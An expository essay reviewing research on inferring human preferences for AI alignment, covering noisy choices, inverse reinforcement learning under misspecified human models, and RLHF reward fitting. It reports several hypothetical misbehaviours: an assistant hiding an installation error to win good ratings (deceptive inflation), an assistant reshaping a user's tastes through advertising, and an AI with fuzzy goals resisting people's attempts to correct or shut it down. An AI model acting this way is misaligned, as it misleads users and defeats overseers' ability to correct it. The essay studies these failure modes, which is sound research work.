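A person's choices and prices can disagree even when their preferences are stable. Suppose a gamble is worth £20 to Tom, and we offer him £18 for certain instead. If his errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of £8 when he chooses and £1.50 when he names a price, he will take the £18 about 40% of the time but price the gamble below £18 only about 9% of the time. He will look much more cautious when choosing, even though his preference stays the same.

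*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) works out which combinations of choices and valuations stable preferences could produce, and checks 323 earlier experiments against them. Under the paper's strongest assumptions about noise and differences between people, 45% of the experiments fell outside the permitted range, and only 20% did so by more than chance could explain.

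That test is weak because the permitted range covers half of all possible results. O'Donoghue and colleagues ran a stronger test on data from newer experiments in which the same people both made choices and gave valuations. They sorted the data into 84 groups and rejected stable preferences in about 80% of them. Their test assumes that preferences and errors both follow bell curves, so the rejections may be due to that assumption instead. Surprisingly, choosing made people more cautious than valuing in about half of the groups and less cautious in the other half.

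The units people answer in also affect which options they appear to prefer. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) reports that people who valued gambles in money put higher values on the risky ones, while people who valued the same gambles by naming an equivalent probability put higher values on the safe ones. The probability valuations matched the choices people made between the gambles, which removed the overall reversal between choice and valuation. For delayed payments, answering with a length of time instead of a sum of money had the same effect. This could be a distortion in the measurement of a stable preference, but an AI would then have to know which scale distorts it less.

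Some other evidence for constructed preferences has not held up. In 1993 Eldar Shafir reported that people tend to pick an option with many strong good and bad features both when asked which option to choose and when asked which to reject. *Accentuation and compatibility* describes a preregistered replication with 1,026 people. Two of Shafir's eight problems gave similar results, two gave opposite results and four showed no effect.

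So the experimental data, especially the older data, are consistent with a stable preference plus noise. But such a model can fit even if people have no stable preference. One of Armstrong's readers pointed out that we could describe every human being as six feet tall, plus or minus some noise. That might be a useful summary of a population, but it wouldn't mean that a short man's true height is six feet.

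### The inner rational agent

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden made a similar complaint about economists in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). When people choose inconsistently, behavioural economists often treat them as if each had an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped in an error-prone psychological shell. The economists try to correct for the errors and satisfy the agent's preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object that psychology gives no reason to believe this agent exists and doesn't explain how it would form its preferences.

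Suppose Tom takes cake when the canteen displays cake first, and fruit when it displays fruit first. His choice might still depend on the display if we removed all his errors by giving him perfect information, unlimited attention and complete self-control. He may simply feel more like eating cake when he sees it first, and that feeling involves no false belief or mistake in reasoning.

Mindermann and Armstrong assume that a person's planner works with some reward function, even if behaviour can't reveal which one. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden would ask why we should expect a person to have one.

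### Reasons before preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong place to start because they leave out people's reasons. Ann may prefer the sea to the mountains because she wants to rest, or because an old friend lives there. If her reason is the friend, and the friend moves to the mountains, an assistant that recorded only that she prefers the sea will send her to the wrong place.

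They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. Ann first evaluates the options separately on each thing she cares about, such as rest, cost and friendship. She then weighs these evaluations against one another as far as she can, and finally she acts. Her preferences result from this weighing, which may depend on the setting and sometimes can't be completed.

One of their examples is a choice between staying in a democracy while facing a severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone may prefer neither option without being indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, an extra £100 for moving would make her prefer to move, but if the options are too different for her to compare, she will still prefer neither.

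A utility function can't represent this. If she favours neither staying nor moving, u(stay) must equal u(move). If she still favours neither when offered £100 to move, u(stay) must also equal u(move + £100). That makes u(move) and u(move + £100) equal, but she would rather move with £100 than without it, so u(move + £100) must be greater. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people have gaps of this kind in their preferences, and conclude that a utility function can at best approximate human preferences.

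Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest handling mistakes by treating people as making sensible use of limited time and attention. Many apparent biases then count as reasonable shortcuts, and choices that people make after longer thought are given more weight. They think this may avoid Mindermann and Armstrong's result. If it does, it works by adding a normative assumption, though an attractive one.

Their main conclusion is that an AI should follow standards suited to its role, which the people affected have negotiated and agreed on, instead of trying to satisfy preferences as such. This seems right for the emigrant, since a good assistant would explain her options without pretending to have found a hidden ranking. But an assistant booking a holiday for Ann still has to find out whether she wants the mountains or the sea, so the problem of inferring preferences remains for everyday tasks.

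### When the AI changes what people want

An AI may also alter the preferences it is supposed to learn. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) replaces the usual single reward function with a family of them, R_θ, where θ stands for what the person currently wants. The AI's actions can change θ, and the person may score the same event differently when θ changes.

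Suppose Ann enjoys walking holidays, which are worth 5 units a year by her present tastes. Her assistant could show her advertisements until she loves casino cruises, which would be worth 9 units a year by her new tastes and −2 by her old ones. An assistant that maximises her satisfaction by whatever tastes she has at the time will show her the advertisements, since 9 is more than 5.

If the assistant went by her present tastes, it would prevent this, but it would also steer her away from a music course, because she doesn't yet care about the music she would learn to love. It could refuse to do anything that might change her tastes, but even recommending a book might change them. Carroll and colleagues compared eight natural definitions of alignment for such cases and found that each may either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

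*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that if people's preferences are partly shaped by their interactions with an AI, satisfying those preferences is poor evidence of success. Ann could be fully satisfied with an assistant that respects her, but also with one that has trained her to like whatever it offers. A formal definition could avoid this problem by referring to Ann's preferences on a date before she started using the assistant. But someone would have to choose the date, and the assistant would have to either ignore everything she learned afterwards or find a way to tell learning from manipulation.

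### What one reward function leaves out

Suppose an engineer fits a reward function to Ann's choices across her three moods anyway. Under the softmax rule with σ = 1, choosing the mountains over the sea two times out of three means the mountains are worth log 2, or about 0.69 units, more. By the same reasoning, the sea is worth 0.69 more than the city, and the city is worth 0.69 more than the mountains. Under any reward function, these three differences would have to add up to zero, but they add up to 2.08.

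*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses a case with these probabilities. Its circles come from pooling many people's answers, but the arithmetic is the same for one person's moods. The best compromise gives all three holidays the same reward and predicts that Ann will split evenly between any two. This makes her look indifferent, although she has a definite favourite on any given morning. Someone who really didn't care and tossed a coin would get the same reward function.

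Dong and colleagues measure the damage by how much worse the fitted probabilities predict choices than the true ones would. For each pair of holidays this is

(2/3) log((2/3)/(1/2)) + (1/3) log((1/3)/(1/2)) ≈ 0.057.

They prove that the total loss always splits into two parts. One comes from describing the options too crudely to tell them apart, and the other from the lack of any single scale that fits the comparisons. Suppose the system records only whether a holiday requires a flight, and both the mountains and the city do. It treats those two as the same, and averaging over them makes every comparison look like an even split. This hides the circle, so the whole 0.057 comes from the crude description. If the system can tell all three holidays apart, the circle reappears and accounts for the whole 0.057.

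Dong and colleagues tested larger sets of options, using simulated data and real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. As the descriptions of the options became more detailed, the loss from crudeness fell and the loss from conflict rose. The total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, so adding detail can make a single reward function fit people's preferences worse.

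### Can people make mistakes without settled preferences?

Kosoy thought that Christiano's position undermined itself, because if there were no real difference between a bias and a preference, we would have no reason to call anything a bias. Like Nesov, Kosoy thought that mistakes imply a standard, and took that standard to be the utility function an AI should look for. On this view, it doesn't matter that people fail to behave like utility maximisers, because the function is meant to describe how they should choose.

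The experience of the statistician Leonard Savage is good evidence for this view. The economist Maurice Allais gave him a puzzle about four gambles, which Savage later presented as a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
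| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Like many people, Savage at first preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2 and gamble 4 to gamble 3. Then he noticed that both gambles in each pair pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, so those tickets shouldn't affect his choice. Without them, the two pairs are identical. He changed his mind about gambles 3 and 4 and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

Others don't react like this. Experimenters recently gave 147 people choices of the same type for real stakes, showed them arguments for choosing the opposite way, and let them choose again. Violations of Savage's principle persisted even after people saw the arguments for it. Slovic and Amos Tversky had found much the same with a small sample almost half a century earlier. Savage corrected an error by a standard he accepted, but an AI that "corrected" these people in the same way would be imposing Savage's standard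 on them.

Christiano replied to Kosoy that decisions can be right or wrong even in his simple models. If Ann books the wrong week, she will be annoyed in all three of her moods. Tom will regret losing £4 to the dealer, and he can prevent the loss by changing his choice or his prices. So judging a decision to be a mistake may require much less than a complete ranking. Tom's answers can be wrong in combination even if the standard doesn't determine which one he should change.

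Kosoy and Christiano also discussed what Kosoy's method would infer if it were applied to a committee. Kosoy said that if the members cooperate so well that none could gain without another losing, their decisions will maximise some weighted sum of their utilities, which an observer could recover. Christiano objected that hardly any real committee has reached such a compromise. The method would have to predict a committee's deliberations to infer what its members would eventually agree on.

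Kosoy hoped that a good method would do this implicitly, and gave the example of the aliens, who hold red cubes sacred, abhor blue eggs and argue about blue cubes. If they would all decide after enough thought that blue cubes are sacred too, an AI should treat them as sacred now. That follows, but the example assumes that the aliens would all reach the same conclusion. If those who consider colour first would come to abhor blue cubes, and those who consider shape first would come to revere them, the AI has no single conclusion to predict.

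### Definitions that return a partial answer

A formal definition of preferences could return a ranking with gaps, or a set of rankings, instead of one complete ranking. An AI's estimate of either could still be right or wrong.

The gaps may have different causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes incomplete preferences with exactly one completion, which the person could discover by learning more or thinking harder. If Ann has never compared two resorts but would certainly choose the one with the quieter beach, an AI can fill the gap for her. Other preferences could be completed in several ways, as with Ann's job and her father. People may never be able to make some comparisons, such as whether it would be worse to lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda.

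A set of rankings would handle Ann's moods better than a single reward function. In all three moods, she would rather go to the mountains, the sea or the city than spend a week in an airport hotel, so the AI can rule out the hotel with confidence. The rankings would also show that Ann is conflicted about the other three options, not indifferent, which is a good reason for the AI to ask her on the day. But the more the rankings differ, the fewer options the AI can rule out, and some decisions can't wait until Ann makes up her mind.

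Unresolved conflict between a person's values might explain preference reversals. The philosopher Isaac Levi developed a theory of rational choice for people with such conflicts, and used it to explain the reversals seen in experiments. Angner (2002), in *Levi's account of preference reversals*, agrees that someone choosing rationally by Levi's theory could reverse their preferences, but argues that the evidence counts against Levi's explanation of what the subjects did.

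### Uncertainty and fuzziness

Armstrong distinguishes uncertainty from fuzziness, which matters for how an AI should treat these gaps. If the assistant doesn't know whether Ann mixed up two resorts, it is uncertain, and more information would settle the question. But some statements about what she wants may be fuzzy, meaning that even complete knowledge of the universe, logic and human brains would not make them precise.

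Armstrong compares this with image recognition. A system that sorts photographs of cats and dogs draws a boundary that no human could describe, and an AI might similarly use human examples to draw a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable futures. He thinks the AI would be constructing its own concept rather than discovering a line that people already had in their heads. At best, it could represent the boundary as blurred where it is blurred.

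Wei Dai asked whether the fuzziness would ever go away. If it didn't, the AI might keep spending resources forever on things that people might value but don't, and the waste could be astronomical. Armstrong accepted that some fuzziness would always remain, but thought the loss could be worth bearing because an AI that maximised one precise but wrong guess would probably do far more damage. He also thought that people value extra resources less as they get more.

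How much this last point helps depends on how quickly additional resources become less valuable. Suppose an AI spends half of all resources on something that turns out to be worthless. If value is proportional to resources, half the value is lost. If each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value, only one doubling's worth is lost, which is small for a civilisation whose resources will double a hundred times.

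Dai also worried that such an AI might resist people's attempts to settle their own preferences. Suppose Ann decides, after years of thought, that her father matters more than the job. Her values are now sharper than the fuzzy version the AI is pursuing, so she has a reason to shut it down or change its goal. An AI committed to the fuzzy version has a reason to stop her, and might even discourage her from thinking about the question in the first place. Dai concluded that the AI would also have to let people correct it, and that its safety would then depend mostly on this willingness.

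## How far estimates go wrong when the model of human choice is wrong

Suppose Ann has settled preferences, at least about some things, and a definition picks them out. To infer them from her choices, an AI still has to assume something about how she chooses, and that assumption will be partly wrong. Skalse and Abate say that a full account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology, so nobody is likely to have one soon. We therefore need to know whether a slightly wrong model of how she chooses leads to a slightly wrong estimate of her preferences or a very wrong one.

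### Mistakes that do no harm

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set up the problem like this. Ann has true rewards R* and behaves according to a decision model g, so an observer with unlimited data sees the policy g(R*). The AI assumes a different model, f, and settles on a reward function R_h that would produce the same policy under f:

f(R_h) = g(R*).

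The mistake is harmless if R_h is always equivalent to R*. Skalse and Abate use two tests of equivalence. The weaker test requires the two reward functions to have the same best policies, while the stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

The softmax rule does well on the weaker test. Suppose Tom takes his favourite drink 60% of the time and each of two others 20% of the time. He isn't following the softmax rule, because he likes one of the others much more than the last. An AI that assumes he is following it will still identify his favourite, though it will wrongly conclude that he likes the other two equally. In general, the AI finds the right best policies as long as people try every action occasionally and take the best one most often. (This applies when Q assumes perfect choices from the next step onwards. In the version of the rule that Cao and colleagues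 used, Q allows for future slips, and the guarantee is narrower.)

Under the stronger test, the one harmless mistake is a wrong value for σ, the amount of noise in a person's choices, because it only rescales the rewards.

An AI that assumes Tom is perfectly rational cannot treat any of his choices as a mistake. If he presses the wrong button once, the AI has to conclude that he likes tea exactly as much as coffee.

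An AI that uses the softmax rule can still infer people's preferences when they make many mistakes, but not when they usually do the wrong thing. If a man would rather get up early but switches off his alarm four mornings out of five, the AI will infer that he wants to sleep in.

### The distance between two reward functions

Two reward functions can fail these tests and still be nearly the same, so the tests can't tell small errors from large ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced them with a measure of the distance between reward functions. The ordinary distance between two lists of numbers is unsuitable because it doesn't reflect how much preferences differ. Doubling all of Ann's rewards can produce a large distance without changing what she wants. If her rewards are tiny, reversing all their signs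 produces only a small distance, even though she now wants the opposite.

Their measure, which belongs to a family called STARC metrics, takes three steps:

1. Start with a reward function and consider all the others that differ from it only by potential shaping or by how a reward divides among chance outcomes. Choose the one whose squares have the smallest sum.
2. Scale it so that the squares add up to 1.
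3. Do the same for the second reward function, and take half the straight-line distance between the results.

For example, Ann chooses between the same three holidays every year. The mountains are worth 2 to her, the sea 1 and the city 0. The first step subtracts the average, which gives 1, 0 and −1, and the second divides by √2. Her sister likes the mountains best too, but puts the city second and the sea last, so she ends up with 1, −1 and 0, also divided by √2. The distance between them is

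½ × √(0² + 1² + 1²) / √2 = 0.5.

A distance of 0 means two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Ann's rewards are also 0.5 away from those of someone who doesn't care where she goes, so 0.5 is a large error.

The measure is useful because it tracks regret. If an AI improves its policy according to the wrong reward function, the worst loss it can cause, as a share of everything at stake, is at most a fixed multiple of the distance. The worst loss is also at least a smaller fixed multiple of the distance, so a large distance always means a large loss is possible.

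### Why a discount factor of 0.91 is not close enough to 0.9

Skalse and Abate prove that if an AI assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, nobody can guarantee a distance below 0.5. This holds for perfect rationality, the softmax rule and nearly any other model with ordinary discounting, in any environment where actions make a difference.

A small case shows how this happens. Ann can start work at once, for a reward of 0, or take a dull course first, for a reward of −1, and then get a better job worth an extra 1. Her discount factor is 0.9, so the course is worth −1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1 to her and she is slightly inclined to skip it. The AI thinks her discount factor is 0.91. It looks for a reward c for the course and a reward j for the job that would explain her behaviour, which means that

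c + 0.91j = −0.1.

One solution is c = 90.9 and j = −100. Under this reward function, Ann loves the course and hates the job. With her real discount factor, the value of the course is 90.9 − 0.9 × 100 = 0.9, so she now seems to want to take it. With j = −1,000 and c = 909.9, the value is 9.9.

The error is easy to miss because the AI still calculates −0.1 and gives her good advice as long as it plans with the same wrong discount factor. The advice goes wrong when someone corrects the factor to 0.9 without inferring the rewards again. Skalse and Abate point out that published estimates of how people discount the future vary a good deal, so corrections of this size are likely.

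They prove a similar result for mistakes about where actions lead. Their example is a walker on a slippery grid. When she tries to go right, she moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability, and the other directions work in the same way. Here are two reward functions she might have:

| Direction she actually moves | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
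| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

Under either reward function, trying to go right earns 1 on average, trying to go left earns −1, and trying to go up or down earns 0, so she behaves the same way under both. But an AI may believe the floor is firm and that she always moves where she aims. On a firm floor, the first reward function would make her go right and the second would make her go left. The distance between the two reward functions is then 1, the largest possible.

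The third result concerns errors in the estimated policy. Even if the AI has the right model, it sees only a sample of Ann's behaviour, so its estimate of her policy is slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate show that for any decision model in which small changes in reward produce small changes in behaviour, a tiny error in the policy can make the inferred rewards differ almost as much as possible from the true ones. For instance, someone who takes coffee 50.1% of the time and someone who takes it 49.9% of the time behave almost identically but have opposite preferences.

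I find this third result less worrying than the other two. The measure divides by how much a person cares, so a mistake about someone who hardly cares counts as a complete mistake, even though bringing her tea does very little harm.

The first two results are also about the worst case, and the bad solutions to Ann's problem need enormous rewards. If we know that both rewards are between -10 and 10, the inferred value of the course can be off by at most 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. Skalse and Abate accept that narrowing down the possible reward functions could avoid some of their results. But the narrower set must still include the true reward function.

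### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) had already reached a more optimistic answer to the same question in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe the rewards by a few unknown numbers, θ, and measure the error in the AI's estimate by the squared distance between the true θ and the inferred one. They measure the error in the decision model by the KL divergence, which is how much worse it predicts the person's choices than the true model would.

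Their first theorem shows that when actions can vary continuously, even a tiny error in the assumed decision model can produce a large error in the estimate. For any data set and any assumed model, there is a true model arbitrarily close to the assumed one for which the squared error is more than half the largest possible.

Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a person who sets a slider from 0 to 1. She prefers low settings if θ is near 0 and high ones if it is near 1. The AI sees her choose 1 once and infers that θ is close to 1. But suppose people with θ below 0.001 are a billion times more drawn to a microscopic region around 1. The region is so small that this bias hardly affects their behaviour overall, but the AI's only observation falls inside it, and the true θ is close to 0. The researchers think real people are unlikely to be biased at exactly the points the AI happens to observe.

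Their second theorem rules out such quirks. It assumes that the probability of each action is "strongly log-concave" in θ. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make her switch to vanilla. Under this assumption,

average squared error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence,

where c measures how sharply the fit gets worse as θ moves away from its best value. Halving the mistake in the decision model then halves the limit on the error. The assumption can fail in quite ordinary cases, though. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid where going up is best if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between.

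"In proportion" can also be a weak promise. Hong and colleagues show that if the AI has the discount factor wrong, the KL divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (error in the factor) / ((1 − assumed factor)(1 − true factor)).

With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this comes to 500. The limit on the squared error is then 1,000/c. If θ must lie between 1 and 4, the squared error can't be more than 9 anyway, so the theorem gives a tighter limit only when c is above 111.

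The experiments gave much better results than that. In the first set, a simulated person crossed an 8-by-4 grid to reach a goal worth 3, with lava to avoid and a nearer stopping place worth 1. About 30% of her moves went astray. The AI knew everything except the value of the goal, which it chose from 64 values between 1 and 4. Hong and colleagues made the simulated person either underestimate how often moves went astray or care too little about the future. On all three maps, the error in the goal's value grew at most linearly with the KL divergence.

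Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in a video game, Lunar Lander, where the AI had to locate a landing pad from 10,000 observations of a player who misjudged the controls or was still learning. They also recorded 10 real people playing a simplified version. These players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a model to imitate them, and had the AI assume various mixtures of this model and a near-perfect player. The closer the mixture was to the model of the real players, the more accurately the AI located the pad. They saw no case where a small mistake in the assumed model of the player caused a terrible estimate.

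Skalse and Abate object that this analysis measures error by ordinary distance, leaves open when log-concavity holds, and assumes that only one θ fits the data best, which is seldom true. These criticisms are fair, but I think most of the disagreement comes from how much the AI knows at the start, as Ann's course shows. If the AI already knew that the course had a reward of −1, it would only have to solve −1 + 0.91j = −0.1, and would conclude that the job is worth 0.989 instead of 1. An error of about 1% in the discount factor would then cause an error of about 1% in the reward. The absurd solutions appear only when both numbers are unknown. Hong's experiments each had one unknown number, but an AI trying to learn what a person wants from life would have a great many.

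A known bias can even make preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, gives the example of someone standing near a hole with a prize on either side. A rational person walks away from the hole whatever the prizes are worth, so her choice reveals nothing about which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the prize she likes better, so the AI can infer her preference, provided it knows she is an optimist. The same researchers found that wrong models of bias could cause large errors, which shrank as the models improved.

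### Learning the biases from data

A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. He probably underestimated the work. An AI with the wrong theory of his biases might decide that he enjoys writing through the night, and delete his draft so that he can do it again. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) uses this example to motivate having the AI learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them.

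Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem means that this can't work without assumptions, so Shah and colleagues made two. The first was that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. For the second, they tried assuming either that the AI knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person is close to rational.

Shah and colleagues simulated people walking around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some were perfectly rational. Others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or gave in to nearby temptations, with or without realising in advance that they would. Each type also had a noisy version, making 12 types. A neural network learned from 8,000 examples how each type turned a map and a set of rewards into moves. The researchers then used the network to find the rewards that best explained the moves, planned the best route for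 those rewards, and measured how much of the maximum possible true reward that route collected.

| What the AI did | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Assumed the softmax rule | 79.7% |
| Learned the biases, starting from near-rationality | 86.4% |
| Learned the biases, with known rewards for 7,000 examples | 89.5% |

Learning the biases beat both standard assumptions. The main limitation was that the network planned only approximately. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, an exact planning method that assumed rationality collected 98.1% of the reward, while the network with known rewards collected only 86.9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. That conclusion seems too pessimistic for people who make random errors, because when the simulated person was rational apart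 from softmax errors, the exact method collected 8.7% of the reward and the network collected 91.4%.

The assumption of near-rationality was essential. Without it, the AI learned the planner and the rewards together from scratch, and its routes collected only 2.6% of the possible reward. Yet this version predicted people's moves best. On new maps it predicted 72.4% of the rational person's moves, against 63.6% for the version that started from near-rationality. The exact method predicted only 25.7%, although its rewards were nearly perfect. Moves are hard to predict here because several are often equally good. Choosing between these methods by how well they predicted behaviour would have meant choosing the one with useless rewards.

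All the people in this experiment were simulated. The assumption that someone plans the same way across tasks is also strong, since a person may be overconfident about driving and timid about money.

### Preference as a score that predicts comparisons

Much of the newer work on wrong decision models concerns language models. Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters see two answers to a question and pick the better one. The developers fit a reward function to the raters' choices and train the chatbot to score highly on it. The standard decision model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, is the softmax rule for two options:

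P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

As before, the difference r(A) − r(B) is the logarithm of the odds that A wins.

In this setting, the formula defines preference, because an answer's reward is the number that best predicts the raters' comparisons. If raters don't choose the way the formula assumes, more data will only make the AI more confident in the wrong rewards.

### Raters who want different things

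Suppose 60% of people value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. If everyone picks the answer they value more, A wins 60% of the comparisons. The fitted reward is then log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher for A, and the chatbot learns to give A. But B has the higher average value, 0.4 × 10 = 4 compared with 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for A.

The comparisons record which option won, but not by how much. If raters made softmax errors, people in the first group would pick B 27% of the time, because their preference for A is weak. A would then win only 44% of comparisons, and B would come first. But if the first group were 70% of the population, A would still come first even with such errors, winning about 51% of comparisons, though its average value would be 0.7 and B's would be 3.

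Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) give a more realistic case in *Distributional Preference Learning*. A company trains an assistant to help students apply to university. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about grants for poor students, so the assistant learns to leave the grants out. This helps most users slightly but badly hurts the students who needed the money.

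Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward function can't take into account, such as the rater's identity, her mood, or the instructions she received. They prove that with hidden context, the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, it beats the others.

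Adding an answer to a Borda count can change which of two others ranks higher, even if nobody changes their mind about those two. Suppose the first group likes a third answer, C, least, and the second group puts it between B and A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so it averages 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so it averages 70% and comes first, although a majority prefers A to either of the others. Raters can also gain by lying. If everyone in the first group claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

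*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that every method of fitting rewards to comparisons amounts to a voting rule, whether or not its designers thought of it as one.

The same thing can happen without any disagreement between raters. *AnyRank* (2026) considers robot controllers that researchers rank by which gets further in a task. One controller finishes the task 70% of the time and otherwise makes no progress. Another always gets 85% of the way. The first wins 70% of the comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry ranking puts it ahead, even though its average progress is 70% and the other's is 85%. Running more trials only increases the statistical confidence in the wrong order.

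Fitted rewards can also reverse the overall preference in the comparisons they are fitted to. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four answers in two groups. Three of the answers form a cycle in which the first beats the second 98% of the time, the second beats the third 94% of the time, and the third beats the first 64% of the time. No set of scores can match this cycle. On balance the comparisons favour one group, but the best-fitting scores are higher on average for the other.

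An AI could avoid some of these problems by asking for ratings instead of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if people report how much they value each answer, ordinary least-squares fitting recovers the averages, which would be 0.6 and 4 in the first example. But this method requires one person's 10 to mean the same as another's, and it gives people a reason to exaggerate.

They propose keeping the comparisons but learning a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range may mean that raters judged by different standards. They tested this on a data set in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, and their method detected the conflict from the comparisons alone. When they penalised answers with a wide range of scores, the reward function favoured far fewer of the harmful answers that users had tricked chatbots into giving.

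*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise comparisons alone can't reveal what kinds of raters there are. If answer A beats answer B 60% of the time, it may be that 60% of raters always prefer A, or that every rater picks A 60% of the time. A chatbot that gives answer A would fail the same 40% of people in the first case, but no particular group in the second. To tell the cases apart, we need each rater to rank at least three answers, which shows how one person's judgements are related.

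### Raters who see only part of what happened

Suppose an AI assistant tries to install some software, fails, and hides the error message. The user sees no error and gives it a good rating. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses cases like this, where raters judge by what they see and what they believe about the rest. It proves that, in the standard setting, the fitted reward measures how good the AI's behaviour looks to the raters, averaged over everything they think might have happened.

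Suppose that, in the example, a working installation is worth 6, an untouched computer 0, and a failed installation −5. A failed installation with a hidden error is worth −6 because it is harder to repair. When the user sees no messages, she thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant left the computer alone and a 10% chance that it hid a failure, so she values silence at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6.

If installations succeed half the time, an assistant that shows its errors earns an average of 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5, and appears to earn the same. An assistant that hides them actually earns 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 6 = 0, but appears to earn 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.7. The fitted reward therefore favours hiding errors, and more feedback of the same kind will not change that.

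Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the AI makes raters overestimate it more than they would overestimate the best possible assistant. An AI may also give up some true reward to stop raters underestimating it, for example by filling the screen with needless detail to show that it is working hard, which Lang and colleagues call overjustification. They prove that if what raters see depends only on what happened, an AI that does best by the fitted reward but not by the true one must be doing at least one of these.

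Designers who know exactly what raters believe can sometimes correct for this by working backwards from the comparisons to the true values. In the example, though, the user's reaction to silence reveals only the average value, −0.6. That average fits an untouched computer worth 0 and a hidden failure worth −6, but it also fits values of −1 and 3, since 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 3 = −0.6. In the second case, the user would want the assistant to hide its failures. Lang and colleagues show that this kind of ambiguity disappears in some settings, and in others is large enough to allow any amount of regret.

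### Raters with limited attention

Even a rater who can see everything may not look closely. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, published in July 2026, Xing (2026) models this by writing the logarithm of the odds of a choice as

η + β × Δ.

Here Δ is the difference in value the rater would find if she thought it through, β is how much attention she pays, and η is a bias towards one answer for reasons other than its value, such as its length or confident tone.

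Two programs might differ in value by 4 units because one has a security hole that is hard to spot. If a hurried rater has β = 0.05, the log-odds are 0.2 and she picks the safe program 55% of the time. A careful rater with β = 1 would pick the better program just as often if the two differed by only 0.2 units. The Bradley–Terry formula treats both pairs as nearly equal. Xing says the second comparison is hard because the programs are close in value, while the first is hard because the flaw is hidden, and argues that subtle misbehaviour by an AI would usually be hidden in this way.

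Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking. Suppose A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0 to every rater. Raters easily notice the difference between B and C, so they choose B over C 88% of the time. They find A hard to judge, so they choose it only 60% of the time against either B or C. The majority is right about every pair, but B wins 64% of its comparisons on average and A wins 60%, so the fitted reward ranks B first. The fitted reward again follows the Borda count, even though the raters here all have the same preferences.

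A better statistical method can't fix this, because many combinations of attention, pull and value produce exactly the same choices. Even if we know how attentive the raters are, adding more of them helps only slowly. The number of comparisons needed to be 95% sure which of two answers is better, when their values differ by a known amount, grows in proportion to 1/β², where β is the raters' attentiveness. Raters who are a tenth as attentive therefore have to make about a hundred times as many comparisons.

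Xing looked for signs of the problem in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. If each model had a single score, only chance would produce circular patterns in the votes. These patterns made up 4.2% of the variation, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. So no single set of scores explains the votes. But the misfit was small, about 0.003 bits of information per comparison, and it was no longer clearly beyond chance when Xing counted a tie as half a win for each model. Different voters asking different questions could also have produced it.

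The formula can fit the votes closely and still give the wrong reward, because some errors don't worsen the fit. If every rater overvalues confident-sounding answers by 1 unit, the votes contain no circular preferences and the formula fits perfectly, but the fitted reward includes a bonus for sounding confident.

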